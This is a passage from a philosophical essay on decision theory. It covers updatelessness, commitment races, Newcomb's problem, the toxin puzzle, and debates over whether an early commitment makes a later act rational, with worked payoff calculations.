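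Participants in the discussion of Soto's post disagreed about whether someone who refuses to pay Omega is inconsistent. Soto had called causal and evidential decision theory unstable because their followers want to commit to paying but then don't pay. Sylvester Kollin objected that a sophisticated agent is consistent in the usual sense, since she foresees that she will refuse and never plans to pay. Soto explained that a stable agent, as he used the term, doesn't need commitments and so always acts as her resolute counterpart would. Kollin thought this definition came close to assuming that resolute choice is right.

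Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, proposed another test, which is whether an agent would keep her decision theory if she could change herself to follow any other. Before the toss, a sophisticated agent would change herself into someone who pays. Kollin connected this test to what Meacham and others call *self-recommendation*. In Meacham's paper, evidential decision theory fails to recommend itself in the glass boxes case, and causal decision theory fails to do so in the Satan's apple case.

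Failing this test before the toss doesn't prove that she should pay after it. *Coherent Care* distinguishes decision theory as advice to an agent with particular beliefs from decision theory as a guide to designing an agent, and argues that the second gives a better definition of a decision problem. Someone designing her before the toss should design her to pay if it lands tails, but someone who advises her after tails and cares only about her money should tell her to keep her $100.

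### Whose beliefs count, and from how early?

Meacham's rule depends on the agent's "initial beliefs", which he considers interpreting in three ways. Using the first beliefs she ever had seems arbitrary, since he sees no reason to prefer them to her last, and as an infant she would have had few, if any, beliefs about predictors who toss coins. He finds it more attractive to use the beliefs she ought to have had if she had no evidence, which philosophers call "ur-priors". The third option is the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one rational set of ur-priors. If there are several, two people in the same situation could follow Meacham's rule perfectly and still act differently.

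One of Nesov's readers invented a predictor that shows how much depends on the starting point. "No-mega" gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Let *p* be the probability, before she meets either of them, that she will meet No-mega rather than Omega. The two policies are then worth:

- Paying Omega on tails: (1 − *p*) × $4,950
- Refusing: *p* × $10,000

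Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Another reader replied that she can ignore No-mega once she has met Omega. But this reply uses an observation to choose the policy. If she may use the fact that she has met Omega, she needs a reason not to use the fact that the coin landed tails, and using both leads her to refuse to pay.

Timing creates another difficulty for the causal version of Meacham's theory. He describes a predictor who fills Newcomb's opaque box before the agent is born. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself in the first moment of her life would still bind herself to taking both boxes, because she would be too late to influence the prediction. An evidential decision theorist would bind herself to taking one box, because doing so would be evidence of a favorable prediction. But if her initial beliefs included the contents of the boxes, she too would take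 both.

Finding the right starting point is even harder if Omega replaces the coin with a calculation, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. An ideal reasoner could work out the digit without any evidence about the world, so she would never have considered both results equally likely. In the discussion of Soto's post, one participant proposed that agents should use whatever they can calculate and be updateless only about what they observe, and accepted that they would sometimes lose money this way. Soto doubted that anyone can sharply separate calculation from observation. He also worried that agents who are updateless about calculations might exploit those who aren't.

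### What it costs to choose from an earlier standpoint

Choosing early can require a terrible act. Schmied adapts an example of Will MacAskill's in which the agent must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover her home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty unless Omega predicted that she would take the right-hand one on seeing a bomb in the left. In that case, Omega put a bomb in the left-hand box that will burn her to death if she takes it. Omega makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

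If her policy is to take the right-hand box when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly spend hours cleaning, whereas if it is to take the left-hand box, she will almost certainly find that box empty. The second policy is better unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, so an updateless agent takes the left-hand box even when she sees a bomb in it.

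Schmied thinks this is easier to accept as loyalty to one's past self than as a rational choice, and suggests reserving the word "rational" for ordinary decision theory. A reader of the post objected that this concedes too much, because the dispute is about what "rational" means. Meacham can't adopt Schmied's suggestion, because he offers cohesive decision theory as an account of what an agent ought to do. He defends the theory on the grounds that its verdicts are intuitively correct, so this verdict counts heavily against it.

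He admits that cohesive decision theory has another awkward result. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will probably start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. Like naive choice, it ignores the risk that she won't keep to the strategy, so it would also recommend that Odysseus not be tied to the mast.

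Even when an agent can be trusted to keep to her policy, she may have to give up some of the benefit of learning. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), a blackmailer has read the source code of a stock-trading program and can predict its behavior perfectly. He has built a computer virus that, once released, will cost the program at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the program will pay. A program that follows causal decision theory would pay once the virus was out, so he would release it. A program with a policy of not letting that news change what it does would refuse to pay, so it never faces the demand.

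The same reasoning can lead to a crash when both players use it in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a version in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees its move before choosing her own. The predictor goes straight if it expects her to swerve on seeing it do so, and swerves if it expects her to go straight anyway. Alice's best policy is therefore to go straight whatever she sees.

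Now suppose that both drivers choose their policies in this way. Say that going straight while the other swerves is worth 10, that both swerving is worth 5 to each, that swerving alone is worth 0, and that a crash is worth −100. Let *q* be the chance that the other driver has committed to going straight. If an uncommitted driver always swerves, a driver's options are worth:

- Committing to go straight: 10 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q*
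- Not committing: 5 × (1 − *q*)

Committing is better if *q* is below about 4.8%. If two drivers both start out thinking that *q* is 1%, both will commit and crash, even if each sees the other's commitment in time to swerve. Waiting to see what the other driver does isn't safe either, because a driver who is known to wait gives the other a reason to commit first. Writers on this problem call it a *commitment race*.

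Soto thinks no rule can tell every agent, whatever her beliefs, when to let her actions depend on new information. Letting them depend on it more helps her respond better to some situations, but other agents may exploit this. She has to decide using her starting beliefs, so if those are badly wrong, later evidence may never correct her policy. Soto doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem, because her opponents would be smarter too, as if she were playing Go against a copy of herself.

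Soto describes open-minded updatelessness as a search for partial commitments that seem beneficial given what people now know about such games. A partial commitment can help a driver avoid a crash she didn't foresee. But if the other driver knows she might still swerve, he has a reason to keep going straight.

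## Do these models justify keeping a plan, or only describe an agent who keeps it?

A driver's commitment to go straight influences the other driver only if he expects it to last. Spohn's early graph assumes that a decision will last, since it has one decision for each act and no later point at which the agent might decide again. One objection, which might be called the *redescription objection*, is that the graph is accurate only for an agent who will keep her decision, so it can't give her a reason to keep it.

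Suppose two women accept the scientist's offer. Each sincerely decides in the evening to drink the toxin, and the early graph then represents how each sees her situation. At noon, one drinks without reconsidering. The other asks herself why she should drink. Pointing to the early graph won't answer her question, because that graph describes someone who treats the matter as settled, and she no longer does. The late graph now fits her better, and on that graph she should not drink.

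Near the end of his 2012 paper, Spohn adds the condition that an agent believes she is rational and will stay rational. Her model should therefore give zero probability to any act that would be irrational in the decision situation governing it. In the early graph, the evening decision governs whether she drinks, and drinking comes out best, so she can be certain that she won't choose to leave the glass. If the graph has a decision at noon instead, the same condition makes her certain that she won't choose to drink. Spohn tells her to decide at whichever time has the higher expected utility, which favours the evening, but this advice is useful only on the assumption that she can settle the matter in the evening.

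It helps to separate four claims, because they need different arguments:

- Committing herself early would pay.
- She can commit herself just by deciding.
- Once she has committed herself, it is rational for her to carry out the act.
- The causal model proves that carrying out the act is rational.

### How much is an unreliable commitment worth?

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem decides to take one box before the prediction but might change her mind afterwards. Let *s* be the chance that she keeps her decision. The calculation below isn't Spohn's. It uses the same payoffs as before and a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

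If the predictor foresees her final act, including any change of mind, the chance that the opaque box is full is 0.99 × *s* + 0.01 × (1 − *s*), or 0.98*s* + 0.01. She also collects the extra $1,000 if she changes her mind. Deciding on one box is therefore worth:

$1,000,000 × (0.98*s* + 0.01) + $1,000 × (1 − *s*)

If the predictor detects only her early decision, the chance that the box is full is 99% whatever she does later, and deciding on one box is worth:

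$990,000 + $1,000 × (1 − *s*)

| Chance that she keeps the decision | Predictor foresees her final act | Predictor detects only her early decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $990,500 |
| 0% | $11,000 | $991,000 |

When the predictor foresees the final act, each percentage point of reliability in keeping a decision to take one box is worth $9,790. Deciding on both boxes and sticking to that is worth $11,000, so deciding on one box is better if there is any chance that she will keep the decision. By the same figures, someone who would keep her decision half the time should be willing to pay up to $489,500 for a contract that forces her to keep it, and someone who would keep it 99% of the time should pay up to $9,790. Someone certain to keep her decision would gain nothing from the contract. This strongly supports the claim that committing early is beneficial.

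It doesn't follow that she should take one box when the time comes. A predictor who foresees her final act must be responding to something that exists before it, such as how firm her resolve is. Firm resolve is worth up to $979,000 to her before the prediction, but afterwards it only costs her the $1,000. In Spohn's graphs, only a decision may cause an act, so her resolve can't appear as a separate cause. He has to count it as part of the decision, which means that someone whose resolve is weak has not really decided.

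When the predictor detects only the early decision, an unreliable agent does slightly better than a reliable one. The naive chooser gets the best result, $991,000. As in the toxin puzzle, an agent can't get this by planning to change her mind, but if she changed it unexpectedly after the prediction, she would have nothing to regret.

Both formulas take *s* as given, but the agent's estimate of it should depend on how she expects to reason later. If she expects to compare the two acts as a causal decision theorist would, *s* is close to 0, and if she expects to treat the question as settled, it is close to 1. Either expectation could be correct. She can use the calculation to work out how much she would gain by being someone who treats the question as settled, but not whether such a person reasons well.

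### Can people commit themselves by deciding?

Some of Spohn's readers complain that he shows what a committed agent would gain without arguing that anyone can commit herself in this way. In their view, the agent makes the real decision when the time comes to act, and she can take or ignore her earlier decision as she would a close friend's advice. People who swear they will wash the dishes tomorrow, for example, often put it off again.

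Others find it obvious that an early decision can be final, because they have made such decisions themselves. A cyclist who sets out to ride a hundred miles may stop exhausted after forty, rest until her determination returns, and then finish the ride. But a critic can say that she made her final decision when she stopped to rest, and that her decision at the start was only one influence on it. Both descriptions fit everything the cyclist did, so her success doesn't show which one is right.

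The fact that people sometimes fail to keep their commitments also proves little. People sometimes fail to follow whatever decision theory we consider, and nobody concludes that all decision theories are incoherent. A computer program could be completely reliable if it stored its early decision, checked its memory before deliberating, and carried out whatever it found there. So an agent's early decision can settle a later act without contradiction. Unlike this program, though, a person can remember her decision and still wonder whether to carry it out.

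Another reply uses the toxin puzzle against the critics, but it goes too far. According to this reply, if nobody can settle in the evening what she will do at noon, the cerebroscope never has an intention to detect, and the story makes no sense. But the story requires only that the device would recognize an intention to drink if it found one. It might scan a thousand people who want the money and correctly report that none of them has the intention, which is roughly what Kavka would expect.

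The statistician Neal makes a related criticism in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He thinks Spohn's account of Newcomb's problem contradicts the common-sense view that people can reconsider an opinion and come to a quite different one. Neal makes this freedom a condition of the problem. His participants may have thought about the boxes before the prediction, but afterwards they have plenty of time to think again, with pencil and paper if they want. He means "free" in the ordinary sense and doesn't assume that their choices are uncaused.

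Neal's criticism is most damaging to the idea that people were committed to one box all along. It is less damaging to an explicit early decision, because someone who is free to reconsider may not do so. A woman may be free to leave her husband even though both of them are rightly certain that she won't. Spohn requires the agent to rule out reconsidering, but she can still be capable of it. Still, if Neal is right about the conditions, the agent could always ask what to do when she reaches the boxes, and the early graph contains no answer to that question.

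He also considers how a predictor could work, and argues that a moderately accurate one is feasible with present technology because it could use statistical patterns in facts such as a participant's age or grades. In such cases he recommends taking both boxes. To the extent that the predictor relies on facts like these, which the participant's decision can't influence, the situation fits Eells's graph, and Spohn should agree with the recommendation.

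A nearly perfect predictor is a different matter. Neal argues that it would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may never be possible. On some theories of consciousness the simulation would be conscious too, so someone deliberating about the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. Neal concludes that causal decision theory then recommends one box. To see why, suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares only about how much the real participant wins. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is the real participant, it costs $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by:

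0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This argument justifies the act itself, not just an earlier decision, and it doesn't require her to keep a commitment, because for all she knows she is deciding before the prediction. But it applies only to predictors who work by simulation. It doesn't justify drinking the toxin, because that agent knows at noon that the cerebroscope took its reading the night before.

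### Can a good disposition lead to an irrational act?

A two-boxer can accept that commitment pays and that some people are capable of it, while denying that it is rational to leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz takes this view in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calling it irrational to take one box even though nearly everyone who does so gets rich. One-boxers taunt two-boxers with "Why ain'cha rich?", which David Lewis used as the title of a 1981 paper. Spohn reports that two-boxers usually answer by asking what anyone can do if irrationality is rewarded.

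Chappell argues in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that being irrational can be beneficial. A demon might scan people's brains and torture everyone whose rationality is above some minimum. Someone might offer prizes for sincerely believing the conclusion of a bad argument. Being irrational would be useful in these cases, but the argument would still be bad.

Chappell also adapts Parfit's story about the bomb and the coconut. In his version, Joe takes a pill that visibly disposes him to ignore threats, and his neighbour Tom stops making them. Then a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten to blow them both up unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Joe ignores him, and the bomb goes off. Taking the pill was a good idea, but Chappell thinks acting on the disposition it gave Joe was disastrously foolish.

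In Newcomb's problem, this means that a two-boxer would like to have the one-boxer's disposition but needn't envy the one-boxer's choice. The disposition would lead the predictor to fill the opaque box, and she would then like to take both boxes, contrary to the prediction, which is the $991,000 result again.

One commenter on Chappell's post objected that his demon punishes people for how they think, regardless of what they would do, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they would do. A theory might be the best one for cases like Newcomb's even if the demon would punish its followers. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't resolve Joe's case. Tom responds only to what Joe would do if threatened, and ignoring the final threat still gets Joe killed.

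Another commenter suggested that people in such stories want others to *believe* they are irrational, and have to be irrational only because the other party can't be fooled. That seems right about Joe. If he could have convinced Tom without taking the pill, he would have had the same protection and could still have shined the shoes when the threat came. The agent in the toxin case would also prefer that the cerebroscope detect the intention without having to drink the toxin.

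Spohn gave the two-boxer's answer for many years, but now finds it "self-pitying". He thinks it "must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". This can't be right as a general principle, because Chappell's demon could give the followers of any sensible theory a reason to complain. Schwarz makes a similar point about Newcomb's Revenge. A one-boxer might call it unfair, but Schwarz sees no relevant difference between favouring people disposed to two-box and favouring people disposed to one-box.

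A narrower version of Spohn's complaint is more convincing. Suppose a woman hears about the boxes before the prediction and is able to commit herself to taking one, but doesn't. By her own causal reasoning she has missed an opportunity worth $979,000, and she can't blame the predictor. If she wasn't able to commit herself, or heard about the boxes too late, her complaint against the predictor is fair. The narrower version therefore depends on the claim that people can commit themselves by deciding, and it is a criticism of her failure to decide. It gives a woman who did decide to take one box no reason to leave the $1,000 once it is in front of her.

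### Judging a theory by its followers' results

Some philosophers supply that reason by changing what decision theory evaluates. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher revises an early theory of Gauthier's that first asks which disposition would serve an agent best. He prefers his theory to causal decision theory because he thinks it better serves the purposes for which people ordinarily use the notion of rationality, though he doesn't think intuitions about particular cases strongly favour either theory.

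This approach doesn't need the early graph's assumption that the agent has already decided. Her disposition can influence the predictor even if she has never thought about the boxes. But the theory needs a time from which to compare dispositions. In Newcomb's problem, this "critical point" comes before the agent visits the predictor. If the predictor worked from a snapshot of the universe taken a billion years ago, a disposition she had at the critical point couldn't influence the prediction, and the theory might recommend taking both boxes. The causal version of Meacham's theory has the same difficulty with a predictor who fills the boxes before the agent is born.

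Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, gives a more general defence of judging theories by results. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing drugs, who varies the treatment, controls for irrelevant factors, and records who gets better. A decision theorist should do the same in thought experiments and record who achieves what they value, but it is hard to choose what to vary.

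He illustrates this with James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Monday, a psychologist offers a woman a $1,000 bill. He tells her that on Friday he predicted her choice and put $1,000,000 in her bank account if he expected her to refuse. If an experimenter varied only her act and left the bank account as it was, accepting would always leave her $1,000 better off. If the experimenter instead varied her decision theory, and the psychologist responded to it, women whose theory told them to refuse would usually be about a million dollars richer than those whose theory told them to accept.

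So Greene thinks that causal decision theorists and one-boxers needn't disagree about expected utility at all. They can agree that causes matter and disagree about whether to measure the effects of acts or of decision theories. An evidential decision theorist would vary the act too, but wouldn't hold the prediction fixed while doing so. Spohn's early graph suggests a further experiment, in which the experimenter varies the decision. If the predictor responds to the decision or the theory, the experiments favour these choices:

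| What the experimenter varies | Opaque box | Glass boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with the prediction held fixed | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The act, with the prediction not held fixed | One box | Both boxes |
| The early decision | One box | One box |
| The decision theory | One box | One box |

Evidential decision theorists get rich in the original problem, but Greene doesn't think this vindicates them. When the agent can see what is in the boxes before choosing, as in a variant he cites from Gibbard and Harper, they do as badly as causal decision theorists (see the column for glass boxes).

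An agent can also make money because she has false beliefs. If she sincerely but wrongly expects to drink the toxin, she gets paid and stays well. Greene wouldn't count this in favour of her way of choosing, because in his experiments the situation is as the agent believes it to be, which removes any advantage or disadvantage of being mistaken. The $991,000 that someone wins by wrongly expecting to take only one box wouldn't count in favour of the theory she follows either.

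Greene draws partly on the economist Thomas Schelling. In one game, two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if their answers match. Greene says that under standard game theory they should choose at random, which would make them win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best available rule is rational, whatever its justification.

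The coin game is persuasive partly because following the rule doesn't conflict with doing the best act. A player who expects her partner to say "heads" does best by saying "heads" too. In Newcomb's problem, however, a player who follows the more successful theory gives up $1,000 that she could have had. A drug trial may establish that a course of ten tablets works better than no treatment without establishing that the tenth tablet does any good. Greene's experiments likewise show which theory it is best to follow, but concluding that each act the theory recommends is rational requires a further principle. Levy and Parfit both reject this principle, so more evidence that one-boxers are rich won't change their minds.

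In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that people on both sides say one theory does better than another without defining what doing well means. He proposes a measure similar to Greene's, based on what would happen if someone imposed a decision theory on a whole population, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is what he calls "personal decision theory". Under this theory, each agent should choose the action that she believes would maximize her *own* utility, whereas the usual causal formula uses an average over the population.

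A measure of this kind makes the disagreement more precise, but a one-boxer and a two-boxer who agreed on it could still disagree about when to start measuring. If everyone learned to take one box before the predictor examined them, they would get about $979,000 more than if everyone had learned to take both. If the lessons came after the prediction, they could change only what people did at the boxes, and the people who learned to take both would get $1,000 more.

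### What does the graph prove?

Spohn uses his early graph to prove that an agent ought to decide on one box if her decision influences the prediction, she will do what she decides, and she ought to maximize the expected utility of her decision. The proof uses only ordinary causation, which two-boxers had generally assumed to support taking both boxes.

None of the three suppositions comes from the graph. Whether her decision influences the prediction depends on how the predictor works, and whether she will do what she decides depends on her. Spohn and the two-boxers disagree about whether to judge her decision instead of her act.

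In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn acknowledges that his treatment owes a great deal to resolute choice, which he hopes to include in his extended theory. But including it doesn't supply the further reason for drinking at noon that the pragmatic argument for resolute choice lacks.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone who is able to take one box without any precommitment *should* do so. A functional decision theorist doesn't rely on having decided early. She regards her choice as the result of a calculation that the predictor has already modelled, and she expects that calculation to give the same answer every time, just as 6,288 + 1,048 does. She can therefore reconsider at the boxes as often as she likes, whereas Spohn's agent has to avoid reconsidering.

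Unlike the early graph, this gives her a reason to take one box at the moment of choice. But she has to accept that she should choose as if she were settling the result of the calculation wherever it occurs, including in the predictor's model of her. A two-boxer will object that the predictor has already finished with its model, and that she can now settle only whether to pick up the second box.
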